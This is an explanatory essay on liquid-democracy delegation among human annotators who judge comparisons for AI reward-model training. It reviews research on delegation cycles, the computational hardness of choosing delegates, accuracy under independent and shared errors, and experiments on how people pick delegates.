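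If only half the annotators worked at a time, half the votes would go unused without delegation. Delegation reduces this loss, and cycles can reduce it further. Brill and colleagues simulated pools of 20 to 200 voters who took part about half the time on average. In equilibrium, pools with cycles cast 95 to 97 per cent of their votes. When the researchers broke each cycle by removing one member's delegation at random, the share fell to between 86 and 93 per cent, because votes that reached that person could not be passed on. They also prove that a single cycle through everyone wastes the fewest votes. If twenty annotators in such a cycle each flipped a fair coin to decide whether to vote or delegate, they would all delegate at once, and lose every vote, about one time in a million. However, the cycle would ignore whom they trust.

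In reward model training, an item that nobody judges adds no term to the Bradley–Terry sum. If annotators outside the delegation cycle have judged the item, it stays in the sum but reflects only their views, so the developer would undercount the annotators in the cycle because of whom they trust.

The makers of LiquidFeedback advise against repairing such losses automatically. In *The Temporal Dimension in the Analysis of Liquid Democracy Delegation Graphs*, Behrens, Kistner and colleagues (2021) argue that people watch their delegates over many votes and replace them if necessary. If software recovered unused votes, the network might "lose its ability to learn". This argument is reasonable when delegates neglect their duties, but in a rota a judgement is missing because of a coin toss, so annotators have nothing to learn from its absence.

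A developer could therefore return the item to a random member of the cycle. Everyone who had no delegate would gain one, and nobody would be worse off. For the circle of three with δ = 0.01, this would raise total welfare from 0.765 to 0.891.

Annotators could instead list backup delegates. According to *Liquid Democracy with Ranked Delegations*, ranked lists make it more likely that a vote reaches somebody who casts it, but the system then needs a rule for choosing between several possible paths. Behrens (2015) reports in *Circular Delegations* that if such a rule respects people's freely chosen delegates and meets a few other basic requirements, it either treats delegators and direct voters unequally or sometimes produces negative voting weight, where support for an option counts against it. Returning the occasional item avoids these complications.

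### A planned rota does better

If people choose independently at random whether to judge or delegate, they can't all be guaranteed more than a quarter of the utility they would get from their favourite option. Suppose Ada and Bo judge with probabilities a and b, and each gets a utility of 1 from delegating to the other when the other judges, and 0 otherwise. Ada's expected utility is (1 − a)b and Bo's is (1 − b)a. Their product is a(1 − a) × b(1 − b), which is never more than 1/16, so at least one of them gets ¼ or less.

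A developer who knows everyone's favourite can raise the guaranteed minimum by coordinating when annotators delegate. The developer divides the annotators into three shifts so that nobody shares a shift with their favourite. This is always possible because each person has only one favourite, so each connected group contains at most one loop. The shifts take turns delegating, one per item, while the other two judge. Annotators who are their own favourites judge every item.

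All the others then delegate a third of their items, and their favourite is always available to judge those items. They get at least a third of their favourite's utility, and total welfare is at least OPT/3, which matches the planner's guarantee from an earlier method. However, that method fixed everyone's role and could leave some annotators with nothing. If no loop has an odd number of people, two alternating shifts are enough and everyone gets at least half.

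For Ada, Bo and Chen, the three-shift rota reaches the optimum of 1 + 2δ on every item, loses no votes, and still divides the benefit equally over time. However, most annotators judge two thirds of their items instead of half, and the developer has to enforce the schedule because Ada would still rather delegate to Bo whenever both are due to judge.

### Whether a fast method can match the theorem

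Noel and colleagues leave open the problem of finding a fast algorithm that matches the existence theorem for every ε above 0. No solution appears in the reading list that Papasotiropoulos and Schmidt-Kraepelin published in March 2025 or in the 2026 survey by Grossi and colleagues. *Generalizing Liquid Democracy to multi-agent delegation* obtains exact equilibria but changes how votes count, and proving that an equilibrium exists doesn't provide a fast way to find it. Brill and colleagues also leave open how hard it is to compute equilibria or optimal delegations in their model.

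No fast algorithm can match the theorem for every ε unless P = NP. At ε = 1, any set of choices counts as an ε-equilibrium, so matching the theorem would mean reaching OPT itself, which is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, fast algorithms also cannot guarantee more than 10/11 of OPT, so they cannot match the theorem for any ε above 10/11.

Choosing judges at random doesn't avoid the limit. Suppose an algorithm gives each annotator a probability of judging. A planner can go through the annotators one at a time and make each a judge or a delegator, whichever gives the higher expected welfare when everyone who delegates uses the best available judge. This expectation is easy to calculate and never falls from one step to the next. The resulting fixed group of judges does at least as well as the random choices do on average, so the limit applies to both. Chen and colleagues mention the same technique, the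 method of conditional expectations, as a way to remove the randomness from their own algorithm.

For very small ε, the algorithm would have to find a nearly exact equilibrium. Computer scientists believe this is hard for games in general, although delegation games might be easier. The limit of 10/11 leaves open whether a fast algorithm could find a ½-equilibrium with half of OPT. At ε = ¾, the greedy rule guarantees a quarter of OPT, compared with three quarters in the theorem.

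## Noisy judgements and the search for a correct answer

The welfare guarantees concern how well delegates serve the annotators who chose them. These guarantees weaken only gradually when annotators misjudge whom to trust. On a question with a correct answer, such as the maximum dose of a painkiller, the developer cares about accuracy, the probability that the weighted majority picks that answer. Accuracy can fall even if everyone who delegates chooses someone with better judgement than their own, as in the earlier example of five annotators.

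### One expert or a hundred ordinary annotators

The usual model gives each annotator i a probability p_i of judging correctly. In its simplest form, annotators make mistakes independently, so Bo is no more likely to be wrong on the items Ada gets wrong than on other items.

Suppose 101 annotators each judge an item independently and are right 60 per cent of the time. On average about 61 of them are right, with a standard deviation of about 5. A majority needs only 51, so the group's vote is right about 98 per cent of the time. If they all delegate to one expert who is right 80 per cent of the time, the group's accuracy falls to 80 per cent. A majority vote among 17 of the annotators would be about as accurate.

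When everyone delegates to the expert, the average number of correct votes rises from about 61 to 81, but the votes are either all correct or all wrong. The majority becomes less accurate long before everyone has delegated. In the table, the expert is one of the 101 voters.

| Annotators who delegate to the expert | Expert's weight | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 98% |
| 10 | 11 | 95% |
| 20 | 21 | 86% |
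| 30 | 31 | 80% |
| 100 | 101 | 80% |

With 31 votes, the expert already decides almost every item. When the expert is wrong, 51 of the other 70 annotators would have to be right to correct the mistake, and on average only 42 are.

Delegation is far more useful on questions that most people get wrong. If 101 annotators are each right 45 per cent of the time, their majority is right only 16 per cent of the time. Delegating to the expert raises this to 80 per cent.

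### Why no local rule is safe

*Liquid Democracy: An Algorithmic Perspective* (Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia, 2021) proves that if annotators decide separately, no delegation rule can both help when most of them are wrong and do little damage when most are right. In the paper's model, each annotator knows some of the others and may delegate only to an acquaintance who is more accurate by at least a fixed margin α. This assumption favours delegation, because nobody picks a worse judge and cycles can't form.

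A delegation rule is local if an annotator's choice depends only on whom they know and which of those people are better by the margin. "Delegate to a random better acquaintance" is a local rule. "Delegate to a better acquaintance who will judge personally" isn't, because it depends on what the acquaintance decides. The gain of a rule is its accuracy minus the accuracy when everyone judges. Kahng and colleagues ask for two properties:

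- Positive gain: there is some γ above 0 such that, for every large enough n, the rule gains at least γ in some pool of n annotators.
- Do no harm: for every ε above 0, however small, the rule loses at most ε in every large enough pool.

Positive gain is a weak requirement that mainly excludes the rule of never delegating. The "do no harm" requirement permits losses in small pools, but these losses must shrink towards zero as pools grow.

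Delegating whenever possible fails the second requirement. Suppose all the voters know the same one person and nobody else. That person is right 80 per cent of the time, and the others are each right two thirds of the time. As the pool grows, direct voting becomes almost certain to be right, but if everyone delegates to the person they know, accuracy stays at 80 per cent.

More cautious local rules fail too. Any rule that ever produces a gain must sometimes make people delegate. Suppose an annotator who knows m people, k of whom are more accurate by the margin, delegates with probability ρ. Kahng and colleagues construct a pool in which many annotators are in this position and share the same k better acquaintances, and add strangers whose accuracy makes the direct vote close.

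For example, suppose k = 1 and ρ = ½. One central annotator is right 80 per cent of the time, 1,000 annotators who know the central annotator are right 60 per cent of the time, and 1,000 strangers are right 45 per cent of the time. If all 2,001 judge for themselves, about 1,051 are right on average, and the majority is right 99 per cent of the time. Under the rule, about 500 annotators delegate to the central one. The correct answer then gets about 1,251 votes when the central annotator is right but only 750 when the central annotator is wrong, so accuracy falls to 80 per cent.

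With a smaller ρ, the example still works but needs a larger pool. The number of correct votes that delegation can turn into wrong ones grows in proportion to the pool size, while chance variation in the direct vote grows with the square root of the pool size. In a large enough pool, the direct majority can therefore be too big for chance to overturn but small enough for delegation to overturn. The loss approaches (1 − p_c)^k, the probability that all k central annotators are wrong at once, where p_c is the accuracy of each.

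The annotators can't avoid the loss because none of them sees how many others rely on the same person. A developer can see that number and limit it. Kahng and colleagues describe a centralized method, Greedy Cap, which finds the annotator to whom the most others could delegate and gives that person delegations up to a cap. It then sets aside everyone involved and repeats the process with the rest. Greedy Cap has both properties if the cap grows with the number of annotators, n, but more slowly than the square root of log n, and if every annotator's accuracy stays at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1.

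The condition on accuracy excludes pools where annotators who are always right cancel out those who are always wrong, so that two other people decide the result. If one of the two is right a third of the time, the other is right two thirds of the time, and one correct vote is enough, they reach the correct answer seven times in nine by judging separately. If the weaker one delegates to the stronger, they reach it six times in nine.

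The condition on the cap is strict, since the square root of ln n is below 4 even for a million annotators. The theorem concerns the limit of very large pools, so it doesn't give a cap for any particular pool, and larger caps may also be safe. But it doesn't show that final delegates can safely hold hundreds of votes.

### When the better judge is the wrong choice

Kahng and colleagues assume that people delegate to better judges. Caragiannis and Micha (2019), in *A Contribution to the Critique of Liquid Democracy*, doubt this because someone who is right 10 per cent of the time is usually convinced of the wrong answer, and would regard a person who is right 70 per cent of the time as misinformed. Caragiannis and Micha therefore assume that people who are right more than half the time delegate to more accurate people, and those who are right less than half the time delegate to less accurate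 ones.

Under this assumption, they prove that every local rule can do far worse than the better of two simple alternatives, in which either everyone judges or everyone who can delegate does so to one person. The loss can come arbitrarily close to ½ − α, which is almost half if α is small.

In a version of their example, 1,000 followers are each right half the time and can delegate to one leader, who is right 51 per cent of the time. The other annotators are partisans, whose votes never vary. If the partisans are split so that the correct answer needs all 1,001 remaining votes, full delegation succeeds 51 per cent of the time, while any rule under which many followers vote for themselves almost always fails. If the correct answer needs only 400 of those votes, direct voting almost always succeeds. But if at least half the followers delegate, the rest supply no more than about 250 correct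 votes, and the outcome depends on the leader.

The followers can't tell these situations apart, so a local rule must give them the same probability of delegating in both. If that probability is below one half, the rule fails when the answer needs every vote, and otherwise it fails when the answer needs 400 votes. The example depends on the partisans being split at exactly the wrong point, which would be unusual in a real pool.

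Caragiannis and Micha also show that delegating to a less accurate person can help. In their small example, recast here with named annotators, Ada is always right, Chen is right 70 per cent of the time, Dara 60 per cent, and Bo and Emil 50 per cent each. Dara can delegate to Bo or Chen, and Emil only to Chen.

| Delegations | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 79.5% |
| Dara and Emil both delegate to Chen | 70% |
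| Dara delegates to Bo, Emil to Chen | 85% |

The group needs three correct votes, and Ada provides one. If Dara delegates to Bo and Emil delegates to Chen, Bo and Chen have two votes each, so the group is right whenever either of them is right. If Dara and Emil both delegate to Chen, the most accurate person available, Chen has three votes and decides the outcome alone.

Delegation can improve accuracy greatly. Suppose 500 of 1,001 annotators share a misconception and are always wrong. Of the other 501, 500 are right 99 per cent of the time and one is right 98 per cent of the time. The correct answer wins only if all 501 vote for it, which happens on fewer than one item in a hundred. If the 500 delegate to the slightly less accurate annotator, the group is right 98 per cent of the time, because the result then depends on one annotator being right instead of all 501.

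### Choosing delegates for accuracy

Caragiannis and Micha prove that finding a pattern of delegation that comes within 1/16 of the highest possible accuracy is NP-hard, even for a planner who knows everyone's accuracy and every possible delegation.

They start from a version of 3SAT, a well-known logic puzzle. It has a list of m conditions, each requiring at least one of three statements to hold, and the task is to decide whether all the conditions can be met together. They turn the puzzle into a pool of 200m² + 1 annotators. One annotator is always right and always judges, because it has no links to the others. The others are each right half the time and can delegate only along certain links.

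If the delegations give two people exactly 100m² votes each, the group is right whenever at least one of the two is right, because the annotator who is always right breaks the tie. The group's accuracy is then three quarters. Any other pattern of delegations gives an accuracy of at most 11/16. The links allow an exactly even split only if the puzzle has a solution, so a fast method whose accuracy was always less than 1/16 below the best possible would also solve the puzzle.

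Calculating the accuracy of a given pattern of delegations is easy. A computer can add the final delegates one at a time and track the probability of each possible number of correct votes. The difficulty is in choosing the delegations. Armstrong, Alouf-Heffetz and Talmon (2024), in *Optimizing Viscous Democracy*, note that this is easy too if delegating simply removes a vote, because the planner can rank annotators by accuracy and try every cut-off. They prove that the problem is again NP-hard if a vote keeps a fixed fraction of its weight, such as a half or a third, each time it is delegated.

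Maximising welfare is also NP-hard, but for a different reason. A delegate contributes the same amount to an annotator's welfare whether the delegate has two votes or 200, and the hard cases come from who trusts whom. In the hard cases for accuracy, all but one of the annotators are equally good judges, so only the division of votes among them matters. The proof for accuracy also relies on chains of delegation, because most annotators have no direct link to the people who finally vote, whereas a planner who maximises welfare never needs chains.

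If anyone could delegate to anyone, the planner in this proof could divide the votes evenly. Zhang and Grossi (2021), in *Tracking Truth by Weighting Proxies in Liquid Democracy*, find that letting people divide their vote among several delegates also makes it possible to identify the most accurate delegation structures. Annotators on one platform need not know one another, so a developer could let them both delegate to anyone and divide their votes.

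Unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee more than about 92 per cent of the best possible accuracy (11/16 divided by 3/4), compared with 91 per cent for welfare. A guarantee of half the optimum is useful for welfare but worthless for accuracy, because tossing a coin to choose the answer achieves at least half the best accuracy.

### If the majority is right anyway

Caragiannis and Micha ask why voters acting independently should find the truth when doing so is so hard even with coordination. Butterworth and Booth (2023), in *A Contribution to the Defense of Liquid Democracy*, reply that voters don't need the best delegation pattern if the majority will be right anyway. They rely on Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which states that if independent voters with equal weight are each right more than half the time, the probability that their majority is right approaches 1 as their number grows.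 So the exact pattern hardly matters if enough final delegates meet this standard and none of them has too many votes.

They also dispute that misinformed people delegate to others who are even more misinformed. In their view, people choose delegates by trust and reputation, usually long before a question comes up, and learn over time whom to avoid. This is plausible, but their estimate that such choices account for about 99 per cent of delegations is a rough extrapolation from the German Pirate Party. They do not formally prove that realistic networks avoid the harmful patterns.

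The table illustrates the jury theorem by giving the accuracy of a majority vote among final delegates who have equal weight and make independent errors.

| Accuracy of each final delegate | 5 delegates | 11 delegates | 101 delegates | 1,001 delegates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 41% | 37% | 16% | under 0.1% |
| 51% | 52% | 53% | 58% | 74% |
| 60% | 68% | 75% | 98% | over 99.9% |

Butterworth and Booth are right about large groups of reasonably good judges. But if each member is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss, a group of 1,001 is still wrong about a quarter of the time, and if members are right less than half the time, a larger group does worse. Most comparisons in AI training also go to only a few annotators. In a group of five, the choice of delegates can matter a great deal, as it did for Ada and the other four.

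When the reply does work, delegation may not be needed for accuracy. If the annotators who delegate are also right more than half the time, a majority vote of everyone would be right too, given enough annotators. Delegation then helps by saving work. If 1,010 annotators spread their votes evenly over 101 people who are each right 60 per cent of the time, the group is right 98 per cent of the time with a tenth of the judging. But the developer would have to make sure that the votes were spread out, as in Greedy Cap.

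### Delegation that spreads votes out

Votes may also spread out without a planner. Berinsky, Halpern and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy*, study how likely harmful concentration is, rather than whether it can happen in some network. They draw each person's accuracy independently from a continuous distribution and let anyone delegate to anyone. A person's accuracy can affect how likely they are to delegate and how likely others are to choose them. When delegations form a cycle, the researchers count every vote that leads to it as wrong, the harshest possible treatment.

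They prove that delegation almost never does noticeable harm in large groups if two conditions hold with high probability:

- The largest weight is a vanishing share of the group.
- Delegation raises the expected number of correct votes by at least a fixed share of the group.

This is because a weighted vote stays close to its average when every weight is small compared with the total. If delegation also moves the average from clearly below half to clearly above half for some distribution of accuracy, the gain for that distribution approaches 1, the largest possible. Berinsky and colleagues call these properties "probabilistic do no harm" and "probabilistic positive gain", and prove both for three models of behaviour.

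| Model | Who delegates | Whom they choose | Largest weight in a group of n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upward | Everyone with the same probability, below 1 | A random person among those who are more accurate | At most n^δ, for some δ below 1 |
| Confidence-based | Less accurate people more often | Anyone, at random | On the order of log n |
| General continuous | Everyone with the same probability, below 1 | Anyone, but more accurate people more often | On the order of log n |

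The confidence-based model doesn't require people to know anything about one another. Suppose accuracies are spread evenly between 10 and 80 per cent, averaging 45 per cent, and each annotator judges with a probability equal to their accuracy. The best annotators then judge 80 per cent of the time and the worst 10 per cent. The average accuracy of those who judge is 54 per cent, and random delegation doesn't lower it. In a pool of 10,000, direct voting would almost always be wrong and delegated voting almost always right.

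These theorems don't contradict the impossibility result of Kahng and colleagues, who require a rule to be safe in every network. The networks where local rules fail have many people who can delegate only to the same few, and a carefully balanced direct vote. In the models of Berinsky and colleagues, everyone can choose a delegate from the whole group. Their results also hold in networks where each person's acquaintances are a random sample of the group, provided that few enough people have very large numbers of acquaintances.

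The theorems are weaker for pools of ordinary size. In the upward model with a delegation probability of one half, the proof requires δ to be slightly above 0.875. For 1,000 annotators, the bound therefore allows one person to have more than 420 votes. The actual largest weight may be much smaller, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

The general model also requires a person's chance of attracting votes to change smoothly with accuracy, so that even poor judges attract a few. A platform that displayed a ranking of annotators could break this condition, because everyone might delegate to the top-ranked one. The expert with 31 of 101 votes shows that even modest concentration can lose the benefit of a large group. Berinsky and colleagues also ran experiments, which are needed to test whether people delegate as these models assume. They admit that another of their assumptions, that voters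 make their mistakes independently, is unrealistic.

### When annotators make the same mistake

Annotators who read the same guideline or learned the same mistaken fact at school tend to be wrong about the same items. Suppose that each annotator is right 70 per cent of the time on 80 per cent of items, but only 20 per cent of the time on the rest because of a common misconception. Their average accuracy is 60 per cent. If their errors were independent, a majority of 101 annotators would be right about 98 per cent of the time. Here the majority is almost always right on the ordinary items and almost never right on the misleading ones, so its accuracy is about 80 per cent, and adding more annotators can't raise it.

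Delegation is more attractive when voters share mistakes, because fewer independent judgements are lost by delegating. An expert now has to be right only a little over 80 per cent of the time to beat the majority. But several experts are better than one only if they don't share the misconception.

| Type of judge | Ordinary items | Misleading items | One judge, all items | Majority of 21 such judges, all items |
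|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary annotator | 70% | 20% | 60% | 78% |
| Expert without the misconception | 85% | 85% | 85% | over 99.9% |
| Expert with the misconception | 100% | 20% | 84% | 80% |

The two kinds of expert have almost the same average accuracy, so a developer who tested them on a random set of items might consider them equally good delegates. But 21 experts who share the misconception do worse than one of them alone, because a single expert occasionally gets a misleading item right and the majority almost never does.

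*Liquid democracy under vote correlation* (Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem in which people delegate before a public report or announcement appears and vote after it. The news can take two forms, and each voter's accuracy depends on which one appears. Voters make mistakes independently once the news is given, but their accuracy shifts together from one form to the other.

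In one of their examples, the two forms of the news are equally likely, and every voter but one is right 60 per cent of the time after either form. The remaining voter is always right after one form and right 40 per cent of the time after the other, an average of 70 per cent. If everyone delegates to this voter, who has the highest average, the group is also right 70 per cent of the time. With 101 voters, direct voting would be right about 98 per cent of the time.

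Delegating to people with lower average accuracy can even improve the group's decision. Suppose half the voters are steady and always have an accuracy of 60 per cent. The other half are volatile and are right 30 per cent of the time after one form of the news and 100 per cent after the other, for an average of 65 per cent. In a large group, direct voting is wrong whenever the news takes the first form, so it is right only half the time. If each volatile voter delegates to a different steady voter, the group is almost always right.

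A new guideline could affect a pool of annotators in the same way. Suppose the annotators choose delegates for medical prompts, and the developer then tells everyone to prefer answers that cite a source. Delegates who follow the instruction closely will do very well when the cited answer is correct and badly when the citation supports an outdated dose. A pharmacist who checks the dose will be less affected. Accuracy measured before the guideline was issued doesn't show which delegates it will affect most.

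Whether following the guideline is a mistake depends on what the judgements are for. If annotators are supposed to extend the designers' opinions, the designers may have decided that a cited answer is better. But if the judgements are evidence about the correct dose, the guideline has led many annotators to make the same error, and their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

Gilbert and colleagues propose that people delegate only to someone who is better by a set margin whatever the news turns out to be. With this restriction, a delegation rule is safe here if it is safe when mistakes are independent and remains safe when people choose from a smaller set of better judges. However, few people may qualify as delegates. A looser rule also accepts someone who is much better in one case and slightly worse in the other, for example at least 20 percentage points better and at most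 10 worse. Cycles still can't form, and with a suitable mix of choices each delegator's expected accuracy rises in both cases. But this isn't enough to make the majority more accurate, because too many votes may still end up with one person.

These rules assume that annotators know how potential delegates compare in each case. Gilbert and colleagues leave open how annotators would learn this, but suggest that calibration, reputation or certification might supply the comparisons. A developer could test annotators on items with known answers, including some where the guideline or a common belief points to the wrong output, and report scores on those items separately from the rest. It would have to repeat the test after each change to the guideline and let annotators choose their delegates again.

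## Whether people choose better judges than themselves

The positive results of Berinsky and colleagues assume that delegation, on the whole, moves votes towards people who are right more often. Two research groups have tested how people delegate. In one study, participants knew each other and tended to choose better judges than themselves. In the other, participants were strangers who knew only who the experts were, and they delegated so much that their groups generally did worse than if everyone had voted.

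### Strangers and experts

Mooers, Campbell and colleagues (2022), in *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?*, asked 300 people, mainly students, to guess which of two boxes held a prize. In each round, every participant saw a message naming one of the boxes and learned the probability that the message was correct, which was 70 per cent for experts and between 50 and 70 per cent for everyone else. Participants played in groups of five with one expert or groups of 15 with three experts. In some rounds, non-experts could delegate their vote to a randomly chosen expert. In others, they could abstain instead.

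Some delegation should help here. When everyone wants the same outcome, the set of choices that makes the group most accurate is always an equilibrium. A vote by everyone is not an equilibrium, because a person whose message is barely better than a coin toss does better by delegating. The best set of choices must therefore include some delegation and be more accurate than a vote by everyone. Mooers and colleagues prove this for any finite group with at least two non-experts whose accuracies range from 50 per cent up to that of the experts.

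But the best equilibrium involves little delegation. In groups of five, non-experts should delegate only if their message is less than about 54 per cent reliable, which happens 22 per cent of the time. In groups of 15, they should delegate 16 per cent of the time. Participants delegated two to three and a half times as often as they should have. When they could abstain instead of delegating, they abstained at about the theoretically optimal rate of 40 per cent.

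The table shows how too much delegation affects a group of five if the people with the least reliable messages are the ones who delegate.

| Non-experts who delegate | Chance that the expert decides alone | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 71.7% |
| 22% | 20% | 73.1% |
| 50% | 69% | 71.8% |
| 60% | 82% | 71.1% |
| 100% | 100% | 70.0% |

Two delegations give the expert three of the five votes, and the other two people might as well not vote.

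Even a single delegation can do harm. Suppose Ada is right 60 per cent of the time and passes her vote to the expert. This changes the result only if Ada and the expert disagree and two of the other three people side with Ada. One of those two cancels the person who sides with the expert, which leaves Ada and one other person against the expert. Delegating therefore helps only if the expert is more reliable than two ordinary voters who agree. An expert who is right 70 per cent of the time has odds of 70 to 30, or 2.33 to 1, of being right. Two people who are each right 60 per cent of the time have combined odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, so the expert is slightly better. At 61 per cent, the two ordinary voters are better, but a participant who only compares 61 with 70 per cent will still delegate.

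In the experiment, delegation was less accurate than a vote by everyone in three of four comparisons, while abstention was at least as accurate as a vote by everyone in all four. None of these differences was statistically significant, because the voting rules usually produce the same answer. The researchers therefore simulated the experiment 100,000 times by resampling participants' choices, and looked only at decisions where the rules disagreed. On these, a vote by everyone was right more often than delegation in 70 per cent of simulations with groups of five and 67 per cent with groups of 15. It was right more often than abstention in only 44 per cent with groups of five and 31 per cent with groups of 15. In groups of five, the most common result was that delegation was right on about 46 per cent of the disputed decisions. These were about a quarter of all decisions, so delegation reduced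 overall accuracy only slightly, by roughly two percentage points.

### A task without percentages

The second experiment gave no exact percentages, because they may encourage people to compare themselves with the expert and forget about the rest of the group. Mooers and colleagues recruited 550 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants watched 300 moving dots for one second. Most of the dots moved at random, but 3 or 5 per cent drifted left or right, and participants had to say which. Half the participants could then delegate and the other half could abstain. The experts were the 20 per cent of each group who had judged the previous 40 displays most accurately.

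Unlike the first experiment, this setting allowed for people who are wrong more often than right. About one in ten participants was right on fewer than half of the 120 displays. Their presence should have favoured delegation, but the results were much the same. Participants delegated more than twice as often as they abstained in groups of five, and 60 per cent more often in groups of 15.

| Group size | Simulations in which a vote by everyone beat delegation | Simulations in which it beat abstention |
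|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87% | 58% |
| 15 | 97% | 69% |
| 125 | 95% | 48% |

The experts were not accurate enough to justify so much delegation. On the easier displays, they were right 63 per cent of the time and non-experts 58 per cent. The odds that an expert was right were 1.7 to 1, lower than the 1.9 to 1 for two non-experts who agreed. Participants estimated their own accuracy well, at 58 per cent on average, but thought the experts were right 71 per cent of the time. If that had been true, the odds for an expert would have been 2.4 to 1, and at least the first delegation in a group would have made sense.

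People with the same beliefs still delegated more than they abstained, so overrating the experts is only part of the explanation. The researchers suspect that participants overlook how many independent judgements the group loses, or forget that others are delegating too. In the first experiment, even people whose messages were at least 65 per cent reliable delegated 37 per cent of the time in groups of five, but abstained only 9 per cent of the time. Learning after each round how many others had delegated barely changed what they did next. Showing annotators how much weight a delegate already has might therefore not stop them from adding to it. Letting annotators skip a comparison, which is equivalent to abstaining, would carry less risk.

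### People who know each other

Berinsky and colleagues studied 168 people in six groups of 14 to 50 who already knew one another, in settings such as classrooms and company workshops. Each task had eight yes-or-no questions on one topic, such as recognising landmarks or predicting football results. Participants were told the topic but not the questions, then either answered or named someone in the group to answer for them. At the end they answered the questions they had delegated, so the researchers could compare the delegated vote with a direct vote by the same people.

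Revel's doctoral thesis, *Diversity and Expertise in Representative Governance* (2023), includes these experiments and explains the idea behind them. A group that votes directly needs members who know about an issue, whereas a group that delegates needs members who know "who knows about this issue".

To some extent, participants chose better judges than themselves. They delegated 505 of 1,096 tasks, with rates from 22 per cent on one topic to 80 per cent on another. Less accurate participants delegated more, with the odds of delegating falling by about a fifth for each rise of ten percentage points in accuracy. But the correlation between accuracy and delegation was only −0.17, so many accurate participants still delegated and many inaccurate ones did not.

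More accurate people were also more likely to receive delegations. The researchers sorted participants into four levels, with average accuracies of 43, 60, 75 and 88 per cent. People at every level tended to choose more accurate delegates, most clearly at the lowest and highest levels, though the correlations were again weak. Revel reports that those who received delegations were on average more accurate than those who delegated.

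The effect on group decisions is less certain. Berinsky and colleagues conclude that delegation was more likely than direct voting to find the right answer overall, but Mooers and colleagues point out that there is little data and the improvement is not statistically significant. The experiments are therefore better evidence about whom people choose than about how much delegation improves a group's accuracy. Some participants may also have delegated to save time, since they earned nothing for correct answers and believed that delegating would spare them eight questions.

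### Why the results differ

The participants who knew each other could delegate to anyone, and they had different friends and different ideas about who was good at what, which tends to spread votes out. Only about 5 per cent of those who voted directly received five or more delegations, although in one group more than half the votes went to one person. In the box and dot experiments, only a fifth of each group could receive votes. Berinsky and colleagues note that a study of strangers can't show how people use what they know about each other to find experts.

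The gaps in skill were also much larger among the acquaintances. Someone in the top level had odds of about 7 to 1 of being right, and so was a better guide than two agreeing people who were each right up to 73 per cent of the time. Delegating to someone at that level could help even if the delegator was fairly good, but an expert on the dots was hardly better than anyone else.

Skill is probably also easier to recognise in some tasks than in others. People who know a lot about architecture keep that knowledge, and their friends will have noticed it. But accuracy on the dots varied widely from one set of 20 displays to the next, so even a correct record of who had done best was a poor guide to who would do best next.

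Delegation therefore looks most promising for comparisons where a few annotators know far more than the rest, and the rest can tell who they are. This may be true of medical and legal prompts. On prompts where every annotator is a little better than chance, a developer would do better to collect more independent judgements.

### What a platform could show annotators

Paid annotators are usually strangers who work remotely, so they resemble the Mechanical Turk workers more than the classmates. They can choose good delegates only if the platform gives them the information that acquaintances already have.

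The most obvious candidate is each annotator's score on test questions with known answers, but short tests can make equally good annotators look very different. Suppose 100 annotators are each right 60 per cent of the time and each answers 40 test questions. The 20 highest scorers will average about 71 per cent by luck alone, then about 60 per cent on the next test. People can be misled by this. In the dot experiment, participants' estimates of the experts' accuracy were close to the average for whoever was in the top fifth at the time, not to the later accuracy of people who had been in the top fifth before. Two annotators with accuracies of 60 and 70 per cent would each have to answer about 180 questions before the gap between them was twice its standard error. A platform that tests annotators separately on each topic would need that many questions per topic.

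Agreement rates are cheaper because the platform doesn't need known answers and only counts how often an annotator's label matches the majority's. But this gives higher scores to annotators who share the majority's mistakes. In an earlier example, a common misconception affected 20 per cent of items, and the majority was nearly always right on the rest.

| Annotator | Accuracy | Agreement with the majority |
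|---|---|---|
| Ordinary annotator | 60% | 72% |
| Expert without the misconception | 85% | 71% |
| Expert with the misconception | 84% | 96% |

The expert whose judgement would correct the group's mistake has the lowest agreement rate of the three.

The platform could instead tell annotators how often each colleague agrees with them, but this is worse for a misinformed annotator. If errors are independent, someone who is right 45 per cent of the time will agree on 46 per cent of items with a colleague who is right 90 per cent of the time, and on 52 per cent with one who is right 30 per cent of the time. Caragiannis and Micha assumed that misinformed people delegate to others who are even more misinformed. Showing annotators personal agreement rates could make that assumption true.

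Sample judgements, perhaps with written reasons, let annotators see how a colleague thinks. On a moral question this may be the most useful information, since the delegator can recognise a view they share. On a factual question, people who need to delegate often cannot tell whether the reasons are correct, and may choose whoever writes most confidently. Small samples are also unreliable. If 50 colleagues each agree with Chen on 70 per cent of items, about eight of them will match Chen on every item in a sample of five.

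A label such as "expert" or a count of existing delegations is easier to take in than any of these, but probably more dangerous. In the dot experiment, participants overrated experts about whom they knew little else. Showing counts could make popular delegates even more popular. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (2026), which simulates delegation among voters in a local election in Aarau, Switzerland, notes that no one has measured how strongly people who already have delegations attract new ones.

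### Whether good scores carry over to contested questions

Every question in these experiments had a correct answer, so the experiments can't show whether someone who does well on such questions is also a good delegate on contested ones. Berinsky and colleagues accept that some decisions rest on subjective criteria that their approach doesn't capture.

In a simple model of what a score could contribute, the score measures only how carefully an annotator reads. The annotator reads some items carefully and gets them right, and guesses on the others. A score of 70 per cent therefore means they read 40 per cent of items carefully, and a score of 95 per cent means they read 90 per cent carefully. On contested comparisons, the annotator gives their own view after reading carefully and guesses otherwise. The table shows how often such a delegate would choose the output that Chen prefers.

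| Delegate's score on known answers | Shares Chen's view on 80% of items | Shares it on 50% | Shares it on 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 62% | 50% | 38% |
| 95% | 77% | 50% | 23% |

A high-scoring delegate is a better choice for Chen if they share Chen's values and a worse one if they oppose them, because a careful opponent votes against Chen more consistently. If Chen knows nothing about the delegate's values, the score doesn't help. Scores may be more informative when a comparison is only partly contested, for example when an answer on abortion also states the law, because part of the judgement depends on knowledge.

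Mooers and colleagues consider voters who may want opposite outcomes. They conclude that delegation can help people who share the expert's aims, but that those who don't would prefer a system in which others abstain. In their example with three voters, one of them an expert, the two systems have the same average benefit.

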